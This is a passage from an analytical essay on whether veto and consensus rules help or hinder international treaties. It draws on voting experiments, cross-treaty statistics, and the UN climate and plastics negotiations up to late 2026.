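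Unanimity also takes longer. Teams in Sauermann and Glassmann's experiment needed an average of 5.69 ballots to reach a unanimous decision, compared with 1.73 for a majority. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock included this extra time and effort in their theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As the required majority rises, members are less likely to have a harmful decision imposed on them, but reaching agreement takes more time and effort. The best rule minimises the combined burden of the two. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rule and reported results consistent with the theory. Like Maggi and Morelli's model, the theory implies that a veto is better for high-stakes questions and voting is better for smaller ones.

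Buchanan and Tullock also defended unanimity as a standard for judging decisions, because no member has to accept a loss. Glassmann and Sauermann (2012), in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, found that majority rule can produce greater welfare than unanimity in a public goods game. This result is compatible with Buchanan and Tullock's argument, since a rule that protects every member can also prevent decisions that would raise total welfare.

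### Voting on how many must join

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let players set their own minimum participation clause. The 72 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round they first voted on how many members the coalition would need, and the number with the most votes was adopted. They then decided one at a time whether to join, and could see when their refusal would prevent the coalition from forming.

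Each player started with 10 points, and contributing meant giving up all 10. In the basic version, a contribution gave 4.5 points to everyone in the group. In half of the games all six contributions were useful, so full membership gave each player 27 points. Groups chose a requirement of six members in 72 per cent of these rounds. Any player could then have stopped the coalition by not joining, but all six joined 95 per cent of the time. Coalitions of any size formed in 85 per cent of rounds, and groups earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum.

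In the other games only the first three contributions were useful. A three-member coalition would have left each member with 13.5 points and each outsider with 23.5, while everyone would have kept 10 without a coalition. Coalitions formed in only 47.5 per cent of these rounds. Groups adopted a three-member requirement 59 times, and the coalition failed in 31 of those cases, almost always because somebody refused to join although joining would have earned them more points. In 18 cases the person who blocked the coalition had voted for the requirement.

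McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. Some players would rather give up 3.5 points than contribute while three others end up 10 points ahead. They might still vote for a requirement of three, hoping that others would fill the places. Players might also have blocked coalitions to build a reputation, since the groups stayed together, but deliberate blocking also appeared in a later version that reshuffled the groups.

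Negotiators may therefore set a threshold higher than the treaty needs to limit free-riding. McEvoy and colleagues suspect that some environmental treaties have such thresholds. A high threshold did little harm when every contribution was useful. When only three contributions were useful, a high threshold wasted the extra ones, but a low threshold gave players an incentive to refuse. Small differences between players did not change the results significantly. In some games, half the players received 5 points from each contribution and the other half received 4.

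### Negotiating one common commitment

The damage a veto does can also depend on what the parties are negotiating. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested this with 500 people in Munich. In the main experiment, groups of four had unequal endowments of 200, 120, 100 and 80 points. Until the common project reached a certain size, each point invested in it returned between 0.4 and 0.8 points to each player, depending on the player. Players chose whether to join the talks, bargained for three minutes, and then invested.

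In one version, each player decided only on their own commitment. In another, the players negotiated a separate commitment for each player, and everyone had to accept the whole list. In the third, each player proposed a minimum investment for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all. Some groups had to keep their commitments, and others could break them freely. The table gives investment as a percentage of the amount that was best for the group.

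| What players negotiated | Joined the talks (enforced version) | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own commitment | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate commitment for each member, accepted by all | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One common minimum | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The list of separate commitments attracted slightly more players but led to agreement only 43 per cent of the time. Most players said afterwards that they had not needed more time, so lack of time was probably not the reason. When a group agreed, its members committed on average to 87 per cent of the best amount. In another experiment with identical players, an equal split was the obvious solution, and the common minimum lost its advantage over the list.

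Under the common minimum, each member still had a veto in effect, because proposing zero would have set the minimum at zero for everyone. But the players had less to disagree about. Nobody could bargain to contribute less than the others, and anyone who proposed a low figure gave up the higher contributions the others would have made.

But all the players wanted a high figure, even the least enthusiastic party, in Underdal's terms. With all four in the talks, the payoffs imply that even this player would have done best if everyone invested 75 points, which was also best for the group. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept that some of the 192 countries will be unwilling, and that the lowest proposal from these countries could then prevent any cooperation. They suggest starting with a club of major economies and using penalties and payments to bring in the others later.

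Unanimity over separate contributions can succeed. In *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, players had to reach an uncertain target together and first held a non-binding vote, which required unanimity, on what each should give. They often agreed on the best total and mostly kept to it, even when their costs differed. Groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that never held a vote, so a failed attempt at unanimity may leave the parties worse off than no attempt.

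### Making trade conditional on contributing

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports an experiment in which players could penalise outsiders through trade, as the ozone treaty does. The 600 students played 25 rounds in groups of five. Normally, each player received the gains from trade whether or not they contributed to the public good. If the group linked trade to contributions, contributors traded freely only with other contributors.

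In the version with large gains from trade, each player received 17 points if nobody contributed and 22 if the group linked trade to contributions and everyone contributed. But linking was risky, because a lone contributor in a linked game received only 2. A player did better by contributing only if at least three of the other four also contributed, or all four when the gains from trade were small.

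Barrett and Dannenberg compared a rule that let a single player impose the link on the whole group with a majority rule. The majority rule required three votes out of five when trade gains were large and four when they were small, and those who voted for the link had to contribute for the next five rounds. With large gains, 19 of 20 groups tried linking under each rule. Four of the 19 failed to coordinate when one player could impose the link, while almost all succeeded under the majority rule. With small gains, all 20 groups tried linking when one player could impose it, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the majority rule, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. Total payoffs were higher under the majority rule, especially when the gains from trade were small.

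The majority rule came with a commitment to contribute, so the voting threshold alone may not explain the difference. Players who voted against the link could not block it, but they remained free to stay out, as dissenting states do. When trade gains were large and three others were contributing, a player received 17 points for joining them and 14 for refusing, so a dissenter had a good reason to join once the link was in place. The result depends on trade being valuable enough even after outsiders retaliate, and Barrett and Dannenberg included that retaliation in the payoffs.

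### From students to states

The main reason for caution about the two direct tests is the order of decisions. Dannenberg's players and those at Waseda joined first and then had to accept the result of the vote, whereas states at a treaty conference vote on the text first and can still refuse to join. The fear of losing a vote should therefore keep fewer states away from a conference than from a treaty body whose majority can impose new obligations on its members. The two tests are more like the treaty body. McEvoy and colleagues chose the more usual treaty sequence, in which players know the obligations before they decide whether to join.

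Most of this evidence also comes from experiments without real opponents. In the Waseda, Munich and trade experiments, every player would have gained if everyone had cooperated. Those who held back were mostly free-riding or afraid that others would. A dissenting state may expect to lose from a treaty even if everyone complies, and neither a simpler proposal nor a full-membership clause would change that.

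No player dominated these experiments either. In the Munich experiment the largest possible contribution was 100 points out of 360, and at Waseda any three players could form a profitable coalition. Average coalition size is therefore a poor guide to a treaty that depends on one large state. Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel (2010) found in *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate* that larger inequalities can also make cooperation harder. The groups that succeeded in their experiment agreed on what was fair and evened out the differences between players. Announcing non-binding targets also helped.

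Participants earned about $17 on average at Waseda and about €20 in Munich. They decided within minutes and needed no parliament to ratify the result. Governments have far more at stake and may promise something that their legislatures later reject. In most of these games, software also enforced the commitments. Without enforcement, investment under Schmidt and Ockenfels's common minimum fell from 83 to 52 per cent of the best amount. However, diplomats can talk for years, while the Waseda players could not talk at all, so the 10 per cent success rate under unanimity is probably too low for a real negotiation.

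Professional negotiators may also react to unfairness differently from students. In the experiment reported in *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?* (Dannenberg and Vogt, 2010), participants showed a considerable dislike of being better off than others but only a moderate dislike of being worse off. McEvoy and colleagues use the dislike of being worse off to explain why players blocked profitable coalitions, so resentment of free-riders might lead to fewer vetoes among diplomats than among students. Dannenberg and Vogt found no significant differences between world regions and concluded that national interests explain more of the disagreement over climate policy than different ideas of fairness do.

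## What comparisons across many treaties show

In the laboratory, researchers decided which groups had a veto. Nobody can assign voting rules to real treaties, so political scientists compare existing treaties and organisations. Governments choose the rules for these, which makes the effect of a rule much harder to measure.

### Rules on paper and in practice

Kemp's *Framework for the Future* (2014), a study of whether the UN climate talks could adopt majority voting, reports that 79 per cent of a large sample of international institutions practise consensus, while only 47 per cent have it in their rules. Both figures appear in the paper he cites, by Hovi and Sprinz, but there they cover only environmental regimes and combine unanimity with consensus. They are also percentages of decision rules, not of institutions. The data come from a 2006 book by Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael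 Zürn, which counts a part of a regime several times if it has several decision rules.

| Rule in environmental regimes | Share of written rules | Share of rules used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 27% | 21% |
| Consensus | 20% | 58% |
| Voting (simple, qualified or weighted) | 28% | 10% |
| Right to opt out or object | 10% | 7% |
| No rule | 14% | 3% |

Consensus alone makes up 20 per cent of the written rules but 58 per cent of those used in practice. So Kemp is right that practice departs from the written rules, and for consensus in the strict sense the gap is wider than his figures suggest. He also notes that the Montreal Protocol and the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, had taken all their decisions by consensus, although both may vote.

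These counts mostly describe how existing regimes make decisions. They do not show how often conferences adopted the original treaties by consensus.

### Why bodies that can vote rarely do

The UN General Assembly can decide by majority vote, yet it adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, explains such cases by arguing that states want consensus when they expect to be outvoted, whether they are weak or powerful. Where every state has one vote, developing countries outnumber industrialised ones, so the industrialised countries press for consensus. In the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rich countries have more votes, so developing countries have more reason to want consensus. Each group would most like a voting rule that favours it, but would rather have consensus than a rule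 that favours the other.

The formal rule still affects bargaining. When a group of developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on launching the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States, the European Community and Japan renegotiated some terms. They could have asked for a vote, but Payton thinks they would have lost. In the IMF, major institutional changes need 85 per cent of the votes, and the largest shareholder has 17 per cent, which is enough to block them. A consensus there will rarely differ much from what a vote would have produced.

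Powerful states can also offer aid, loans or support on another issue in return for a state's agreement. Payton argues that consensus makes these exchanges easier because no roll-call vote records which states gave way. The lack of a record also makes this argument difficult to verify.

She tested part of her explanation on the founding charters of organisations created after 1943. Reliable information on voting rules was available for 186 of them. In 68, unanimity was the only rule. Another 102 had a different formal rule, and 18 of those also had a written consensus procedure. In 17 of the 18, members had to try that procedure before voting. Major powers had helped to found 78 per cent of the 18, compared with 59 per cent of the organisations that had a voting rule but no written consensus procedure. The difference fits her argument, but it was not statistically significant at conventional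 levels (p = 0.12). The test also leaves out consensus that developed through habit, as in the General Assembly, so it provides little evidence about the bodies where the gap between rules and practice is most puzzling.

### Which treaties attract more ratifications

The main statistical evidence on treaty design and participation comes from Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*. They studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join, and counted each one's ratifications up to 2006. They recorded whether each text contained certain features, then estimated how the number of ratifications varied with each feature. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, and controlled for each treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open.

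| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

On these estimates, a treaty that would otherwise attract 50 ratifications would attract 35 if it set numerical targets. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators need not necessarily weaken a treaty to gain members, because monitoring and enforcement did not seem to deter states and assistance attracted many.

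That conclusion depends on a rough measure of depth. A treaty counts as having specific targets whether those targets are demanding or trivial, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many enforcement provisions may be too weak to worry a government. The figure for assistance probably overstates its effect, since negotiators are most likely to offer developing countries money when they need those countries to join. The model can also be far off for individual treaties. It predicted 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109 in the data.

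Spilker and Koubi, two members of the same team, found more evidence that depth reduces participation when they looked at individual countries' decisions over time. They used data on 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify a treaty if the researchers classed it as "hard" or if their legislature had to approve it by a supermajority.

### Voting rules after a treaty is in force

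Bernauer and colleagues also looked at voting, but only in the highest body that a treaty sets up, which decides later questions, including amendments, budgets and appointments. They expected countries to avoid treaties under which a majority could outvote them, much as players at Waseda avoided coalitions without a veto.

The data did not support this. In an earlier working paper, also titled *Is There a 'Depth versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, treaties whose main body decided by majority had about 49 per cent more ratifications, but the evidence was weak, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Without protocols, which are often closely tied to a parent treaty, the estimate fell to about 39 per cent and was no longer significant. Unanimity made almost no difference in the main model. In the published version, the estimate for unanimity was negative but again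 not significant.

The working paper's 49 per cent also comes from a model that compares majority voting and unanimity each with the roughly one-fifth of treaties that had neither, not directly with each other. The results also depend on the choice of variables. Numerical targets reduced ratifications by 13 per cent in the working paper, which was not statistically significant, and by 30 per cent in the published version.

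Even if majority voting is reliably linked to more ratifications, the causation could run the other way. Negotiators who expect 150 members have good reason to avoid unanimity, so the large expected membership could explain the voting rule.

None of these results concerns the rule that negotiators used to adopt the treaty, which can differ from the rules the treaty sets for later decisions. For example, a text adopted by vote can give every party a veto over amendments. No large comparison appears to isolate the effect of the adoption rule on which states join, and Bernauer and colleagues knew of no large statistical study that even modelled bargaining and ratification together. The claim that removing a veto over adoption lowers or raises a treaty's membership therefore has no direct statistical support.

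### How states choose their rules

Several studies with larger datasets examine why organisations choose the voting rules they do. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, classified 266 intergovernmental organisations by whether they used unanimity, majority voting or weighted votes. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity, which supports the suspicion that expected membership shapes the rule. How democratic the founders were made no significant difference. Gould (2016) points out that this dataset does not code consensus explicitly, and presents another that does. Without that coding, researchers cannot tell whether allowing dissenting states to stand aside affects which states stay in.

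*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) uses a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random sampling avoids the usual focus on famous treaties and includes small agreements between two states. One team of coders recorded the problem each agreement was meant to solve and another recorded its provisions, so that knowing one would not influence judgements about the other. Where some members were much more powerful than others, the rules on monitoring and punishment often treated members unequally, but weighted voting was not common.

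Koremenos seeks to explain how agreements are designed. She also argues that states often won't ratify an agreement that lacks the right provisions, which would matter a great deal here. But her sample contains only agreements that entered into force, so it cannot show how many failed for that reason. She devotes an appendix to this problem.

Voting rules also tend to come with other provisions that could affect membership. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, 41 per cent of organisations that require unanimity have an exit clause, compared with 57 per cent of those that decide by majority with one vote per state and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. If states join a majority-voting body because they know they can leave, a comparison that ignores exit clauses will wrongly attribute their membership to the voting rule.

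### Why memberships cannot simply be compared

The greatest difficulty with these comparisons is that states choose a rule knowing who is likely to object. At the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s, developing countries held well over two-thirds of the seats and wanted decisions by simple majority. The industrialised countries, which had nearly all the capacity to mine the deep seabed, refused to negotiate on those terms. Payton explains that the majority accepted a rule requiring every effort to reach consensus before a vote because it feared that a treaty without the major powers would fail. If some of those powers later stayed out, the cause could be the same seabed dispute that had led them to insist on consensus.

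Simply comparing the average number of parties to treaties adopted by consensus and by vote can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten uncontroversial treaties would each attract 150 parties under either rule, and ten contested treaties would each attract 90. Negotiators adopt eight of the uncontroversial treaties and two of the contested ones by consensus, and vote on the rest. The treaties adopted by consensus then average 138 parties and the others 102, even though the rule had no effect. If powerful objectors had instead insisted on consensus for eight of the contested treaties, and negotiators had voted on eight of the uncontroversial ones, the averages would be reversed.

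Failed negotiations distort the comparison further because they never enter a dataset of treaties. If consensus blocks ten other texts, the ten that are adopted still average 138 parties, but the average across all twenty attempts is 69, counting each blocked text as having no parties.

Adjusting for a treaty's subject would remove only part of the bias, since two treaties on pollution can face very different opposition. A better study would start from negotiating mandates, so that it included failed negotiations. For each negotiation, researchers would record the adoption rule and what each state wanted before the rule was settled. They could then compare states with similar objections under different rules and see which ones joined, counting both the number of parties and their share of the regulated activity. The study would still miss preferences that governments kept private.

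The most convincing evidence would come from an organisation that changed its decision rule for reasons unrelated to the treaties under negotiation, for example by dropping unanimity for all future texts because its membership had grown. Researchers could compare participation in its treaties before and after the change, and use a similar organisation that kept unanimity to account for wider trends. The comparison would fail if states responded to the change by negotiating their most contested subjects elsewhere, and there may be too few such changes for a statistical test.

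Studying individual negotiations can remove differences in content as a source of confusion. When a text fails by consensus and another body then adopts it unchanged by vote, researchers can follow whether the states that blocked it eventually join. They still cannot observe how many states would have joined if the objectors had allowed the text to be adopted the first time.

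## What happened in negotiations that required consensus

The UN climate conferences have taken their main decisions by consensus for more than thirty years, although their members never adopted a rule requiring it. Because the same states meet every year, the conferences' history also shows what states do after one of them blocks a text or a chair ignores an objection. States in the plastics treaty talks, which began in 2022, soon had the same dispute over voting.

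### How the climate talks lost their voting rule

The conferences bring together the parties to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Convention required its first conference, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. According to *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024), this should have been routine. The secretariat had based its draft on the rules of earlier environmental treaties, and draft Rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Negotiators had the same option while writing the Convention and never used it.

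The Berlin conference was going to consider negotiating a stronger treaty, possibly with binding emission targets. Before it met, members of the oil exporters' group OPEC, mainly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, began to insist that it take substantive decisions only by consensus. Depledge cites two lawyers who wrote at the time that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to keep the power to block a stronger treaty. American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel and car industries advised these OPEC members and passed them notes during meetings, until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

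Like the oil exporters, donor countries wanted a veto. The donors, especially the United States and France, wanted consensus on financial decisions, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. One compromise would have required separate majorities of donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries rejected it. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters vote on everything, including financial decisions, knowing that donors could not accept a rule under which they would always lose. This fits Payton's theory that states want consensus where they expect to lose a vote.

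The parties have never settled the dispute. At every session they apply the draft rules except Rule 42. Kemp dates the Saudi objection to 1991, but he also places it at the last negotiating session before the Berlin conference, so Depledge's later date is more likely to be right.

The parties can still amend the Convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement by a three-quarters majority vote, because the Convention provides for this. They can also vote on a few procedural matters, such as a challenge to a chair's ruling. In Berlin they chose Bonn as the secretariat's home, in effect by secret ballot, which the chair called an "informal confidential survey" to avoid the word "vote".

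### What it cost to overrule an objector

The climate talks have no agreed definition of consensus, and Depledge's examples show how differently conference presidents have treated objections.

| Text | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, 1992 | A handful of states, mainly OPEC members | Adopted |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Six states | Not adopted |
| Cancún Agreements, 2010 | Bolivia | Adopted |
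| Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, 2012 | Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine | Adopted |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Nicaragua, whose request to speak the president did not acknowledge | Adopted |
| Wording to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | Not adopted |

At Cancún the president, Patricia Espinosa, said that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one delegation had no right of veto. At Doha the president declared the amendment adopted while Russia was plainly asking for the floor. The number of objectors does not explain which objections succeeded, since three states stopped the 2018 wording but three failed to stop the Doha Amendment. A state's size alone does not explain it either, because Russia was the main objector at Doha and the amendment was still adopted.

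Russia retaliated six months later, in June 2013, when the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, which prepares decisions for the annual conference, met in Bonn for two weeks. Russia refused to accept the agenda unless it included an item on how the climate talks make decisions. The main group of developing countries wanted to start substantive work, but the chair ruled that the debate should continue. When they challenged his ruling, he called for a show of hands. Many delegations abstained, probably because votes are so rare that they did not know what to do. The ruling stood, and the argument took up the whole session. Later that year the Warsaw conference added a sub-item on decision-making to its agenda, and the parties have discussed it every year since with little result.

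The agreement at Doha gave the amendment's supporters a new round of emission targets. Kemp calls it a "false consensus" that proved damaging, but the damage he and Depledge describe is the loss of two weeks of one body's work, and many of the supporters would probably have accepted that loss. Depledge reports no similar retaliation by Bolivia, and none of the states that presidents overruled left the Convention because of it.

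These cases may understate the risk, because the overruled states lost an argument but took on no new obligations. Russia, for example, could decline to ratify the Doha Amendment. Kemp thinks embarrassment was clearly one of Russia's motives at Bonn. A decision that took something from Russia might have provoked a stronger response.

The Doha president may also have done better to call a vote. His text amended the Kyoto Protocol, so the parties could apparently have adopted it by a three-quarters majority. Russia would still have lost, but under a rule it had accepted when it joined, so it would have had less reason to complain about the procedure.

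### When the more ambitious states used the veto

Most of the vetoes Depledge describes came from states that wanted weaker climate action, but in November 2026 states that wanted stronger action blocked a deal. The 31st climate conference, COP31, met in Antalya under a joint Turkish and Australian presidency, which proposed two linked decisions known as the Antalya Pact. The 2023 conference in Dubai had called on countries to move away from fossil fuels. The final Antalya draft did not mention fossil fuels, although it kept references to capturing carbon emissions, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports.

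National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* lists the EU's members, Britain, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands among the states that formally objected. On 22 November, two days after the scheduled close, the Turkish president of the conference accepted that there was no consensus. Neither decision passed, though the parties adopted many others on separate agenda items. Unlike Espinosa at Cancún, the president faced more than thirty objectors, including several of the world's largest economies.

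Saudi Arabia had already shaped the draft by threatening to object. Tony Goodfellow reports in his blog post *The COP We Need #7* (2026) that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said afterwards that Saudi Arabia had insisted "these words must be out". The presidency removed the wording to avoid a Saudi veto, but then faced another veto. OPEC's secretary general replied to Bowen that the draft had recalled the Dubai agreement in full and that oil producers were willing to accept it.

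The EU's refusal resembles Hovi and Sprinz's case in which an ambitious state vetoes a change because it prefers the existing standard. If the Antalya draft failed, the Dubai decision would still stand. In a joint declaration, EU governments said the draft risked backtracking on earlier pledges. They also rejected the argument that consensus alone justified a weak text, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*.

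The failure also hurt other states. A year earlier, governments had promised to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035. That promise still stands, but governments have not endorsed the draft's political roadmap for it. Ghana, which spoke for the African negotiators, had accepted the draft but criticised it for setting no clear baseline for that money.

A vote might not have saved the fossil fuel wording. The European Commission said that more than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm earlier pledges, including the one on fossil fuels, according to *Efter Cop31*, a Swedish article in *Miljö & Utveckling*. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) disputes a similar claim. It says that the EU threatened to walk out and claimed that 130 countries supported a roadmap away from fossil fuels, although more than a hundred developing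 countries did not. The article was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that represents developing-country concerns, and relies partly on unnamed sources. The two claims concern slightly different proposals, and nobody counted votes on either.

If all of the nearly 200 parties had voted, a two-thirds majority would have been about 132 votes. With 130 supporters, the EU would have fallen just short, though a few abstentions could have changed the result. If Chatterjee and Kung are right, the roadmap would have failed even under a simple majority.

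The weaker text might have done better in a two-thirds vote. Blocking it would have taken about 66 votes, and the objectors that National Herald names total 33 states. China and India did not formally object, and Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the draft. Other states might have voted against it, and the presidency might have written a different text if a vote had been possible. Still, a two-thirds rule could have let other states outvote the EU on a text it considered worse than nothing.

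Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, refused to blame the consensus rule. He said that the same process had produced the Paris Agreement and that the agreement had helped lower projected warming from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, according to Exame's *ONU promete reformar negociações climáticas após reconhecer 'resultados limitados' da COP31* (2026). Paris shows that consensus can produce a major treaty. But it is weaker evidence for the strict consensus Stiell has described elsewhere, in which all parties must agree on every word and comma, because the conference president in Paris ignored Nicaragua's request to speak.

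Depledge finds that requiring consensus did not prevent the parties from adopting the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement or their detailed rules, but that a handful of objections led them to weaken, postpone or abandon many other decisions. The Antalya pact is weak evidence about which states join treaties, because it was a political decision that no state would have had to ratify.

### The plastics treaty talks

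In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly launched negotiations on a treaty to end plastic pollution and gave them two years. The draft rules again allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. At a session in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, backed by Iran, India, Brazil and China, refused to continue until the negotiators put the voting rule in brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that the dispute took two of the session's five days. The negotiators bracketed the rule and noted that the question was open, but they never returned to it.

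Countries disagreed mainly over limits on plastic production. Most wanted them, while a smaller group of mostly oil-producing states wanted the treaty to concentrate on managing waste. The Busan session in late 2024, which was supposed to be the last, ended without a treaty. The smaller group wanted no article on production, and a negotiator for Micronesia said the group would not even discuss the wording. Panama's lead negotiator told the opponents to "get out of the way" and leave the treaty to the others.

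In Geneva in August 2025, the chair tried removing the contested parts. His draft had no production controls or rules on harmful chemicals and was no longer legally binding. Most delegations rejected it, and the session ended without an agreed text. The Antalya presidency tried much the same thing the following year and also lost the support of the more ambitious states.

The new chair of the talks, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano, said on 1 October 2026 that he expected countries to adopt the treaty at the next formal session, in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*. Some governments have become more open to a treaty with optional limits on production, which only the more ambitious countries would adopt. This resembles Gilligan's proposal to bring in reluctant states by setting different obligations, though plastic production could move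 to countries that choose not to limit it.

The dispute over voting now also covers the treaty's own rules, because some countries want every later decision to require consensus. Cordano wants a treaty that everyone will accept, but he has said it must not end up frozen because its members cannot agree.

By 2 December he had released a revised informal text. Ocean Conservancy, an American environmental group, condemned it in a press release, *A Gut Punch*, for giving up on plastics reduction. Heads of delegation will meet in January, before the March session in Nairobi. At the start of December 2026 there is still no treaty, two years after the original deadline.

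A vote could have given the majority a text with production limits, but the states that resisted voting in Paris included China and India. A treaty without them would not cover a large part of the world's plastic production. It might still be useful if its members restricted trade with outsiders, as members of the ozone treaty do.

Supporters of voting often point to other environmental treaties, but accounts differ on whether those treaties allow it. Dialogue Earth says that the biodiversity convention and the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on hazardous waste and chemicals all allow majority decisions. Kemp wrote in 2014 that the biodiversity, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions were operating by consensus under interim rules because their parties disagreed about voting. Both could be right if those conventions allow votes on amendments but have no agreed rule for ordinary decisions,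 as in the climate talks.

### Does a possible vote produce compromise?

Kemp thinks the option of voting helps even if nobody uses it, because an objector that might lose everything in a vote has a reason to settle. Depledge's account gives him some support. Climate chairs have occasionally threatened to put procedural questions to a vote, and the states holding out have usually backed down. In 2012, for example, the parties argued at length over who should chair the group that later negotiated the Paris Agreement. They agreed on co-chairs after a South African ambassador threatened a vote.

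The threat of a vote pushes states towards agreement only if they believe a vote could happen. Nobody expected one at the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which have never used their voting fallback to adopt a decision. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after those of 2015 and 2022. Geo News (2026) reports that negotiators had removed a reference to Iran's failure to meet its obligations, expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and a direct call for new American and Russian arms talks. Even then, the conference president decided that there was no point in putting the document forward.

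Shipping is a harder case for Kemp, because governments can vote on emissions rules and have still delayed them. The International Maritime Organization can adopt such rules by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. In April 2025 governments approved a plan in principle to set fuel standards and charge ships for emissions. That October they postponed its adoption for a year, and they were still negotiating in late November 2026, according to PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks*. Voting can overcome a few objectors, but not a dispute that divides the membership more evenly.

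### A treaty of fewer, willing states

Kemp also argues that a treaty with fewer members may achieve more, an approach he calls "critical mass governance". A large group of countries could adopt a demanding climate treaty without weakening it to attract reluctant states, or use votes to move particular issues forward. He even considers running the whole climate regime by vote and letting states that object leave.

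Kemp's main example is the United States. American negotiators helped weaken the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States then signed but never ratified. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Kemp expected them to block any ambitious binding climate treaty. If he was right, other states gained little by weakening a text to win American approval. Meyer makes the same point about concessions to states that never intended to join.

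Kemp's argument depends on correctly predicting which states will stay out. Two years after Kemp wrote, the United States joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote. It has since left twice, so the concessions that made its membership possible achieved something but did not secure stable participation.

A group of willing states is now working on fossil fuels outside the formal climate talks. In 2025, 87 countries wanted the annual conference to endorse a roadmap for phasing them out, but Saudi Arabia and Russia led the states that refused. Many of the 87 met in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026 to begin writing one themselves, and others joined them at Antalya. A sympathetic article in The New Republic calculates that the countries at Santa Marta together have a larger economy than the United States. That would give them considerable power as buyers of fuel and as investors, but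 less control over supply, since Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States remain outside the group. The group has no treaty so far, so it is not yet known whether such an agreement would hold or attract new members.

The usual argument for consensus is that it keeps such states in the process. Indu Murthy, an Indian climate researcher quoted in National Herald, accepts that majority voting could produce decisions but says it could not compel countries to cut emissions. She warns that states that repeatedly lose votes could walk away. Kemp heard similar concerns in his interviews and suggests limiting access to carbon markets and climate finance for states that do not carry out decisions. That would have little effect on a rich oil exporter that needs neither.

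Murthy's warning is plausible, but large states do not reliably participate under consensus either. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol without a voting rule, and the United States stayed out. It also boycotted the 2025 and 2026 climate conferences. There is no comparable test of repeatedly outvoting a state, because the climate parties have never formally voted on a substantive decision under an agreed rule.

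Kemp expects voting to produce texts at least as ambitious as consensus would allow. That is doubtful, because the majority at Antalya may have preferred the weaker text. His proposals are more cautious than simple majority rule. The one he considers most feasible would require larger majorities for substantive and financial decisions. His ideal system would weight states' votes by their commitments to cut emissions, vulnerability to climate change and population.

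### Who can change the rule

Calls for voting were growing before Antalya and became stronger afterwards. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that Tuvalu asked the conference to examine voting options for when talks deadlock. In an open letter to the presidency, Panama included a route to simple-majority voting among its conditions, and its environment minister plans to raise the issue at the UN General Assembly. The European Commission is preparing proposals to change the consensus model but has not yet offered an alternative. The Arab Group of states maintains that consensus is the only way forward.

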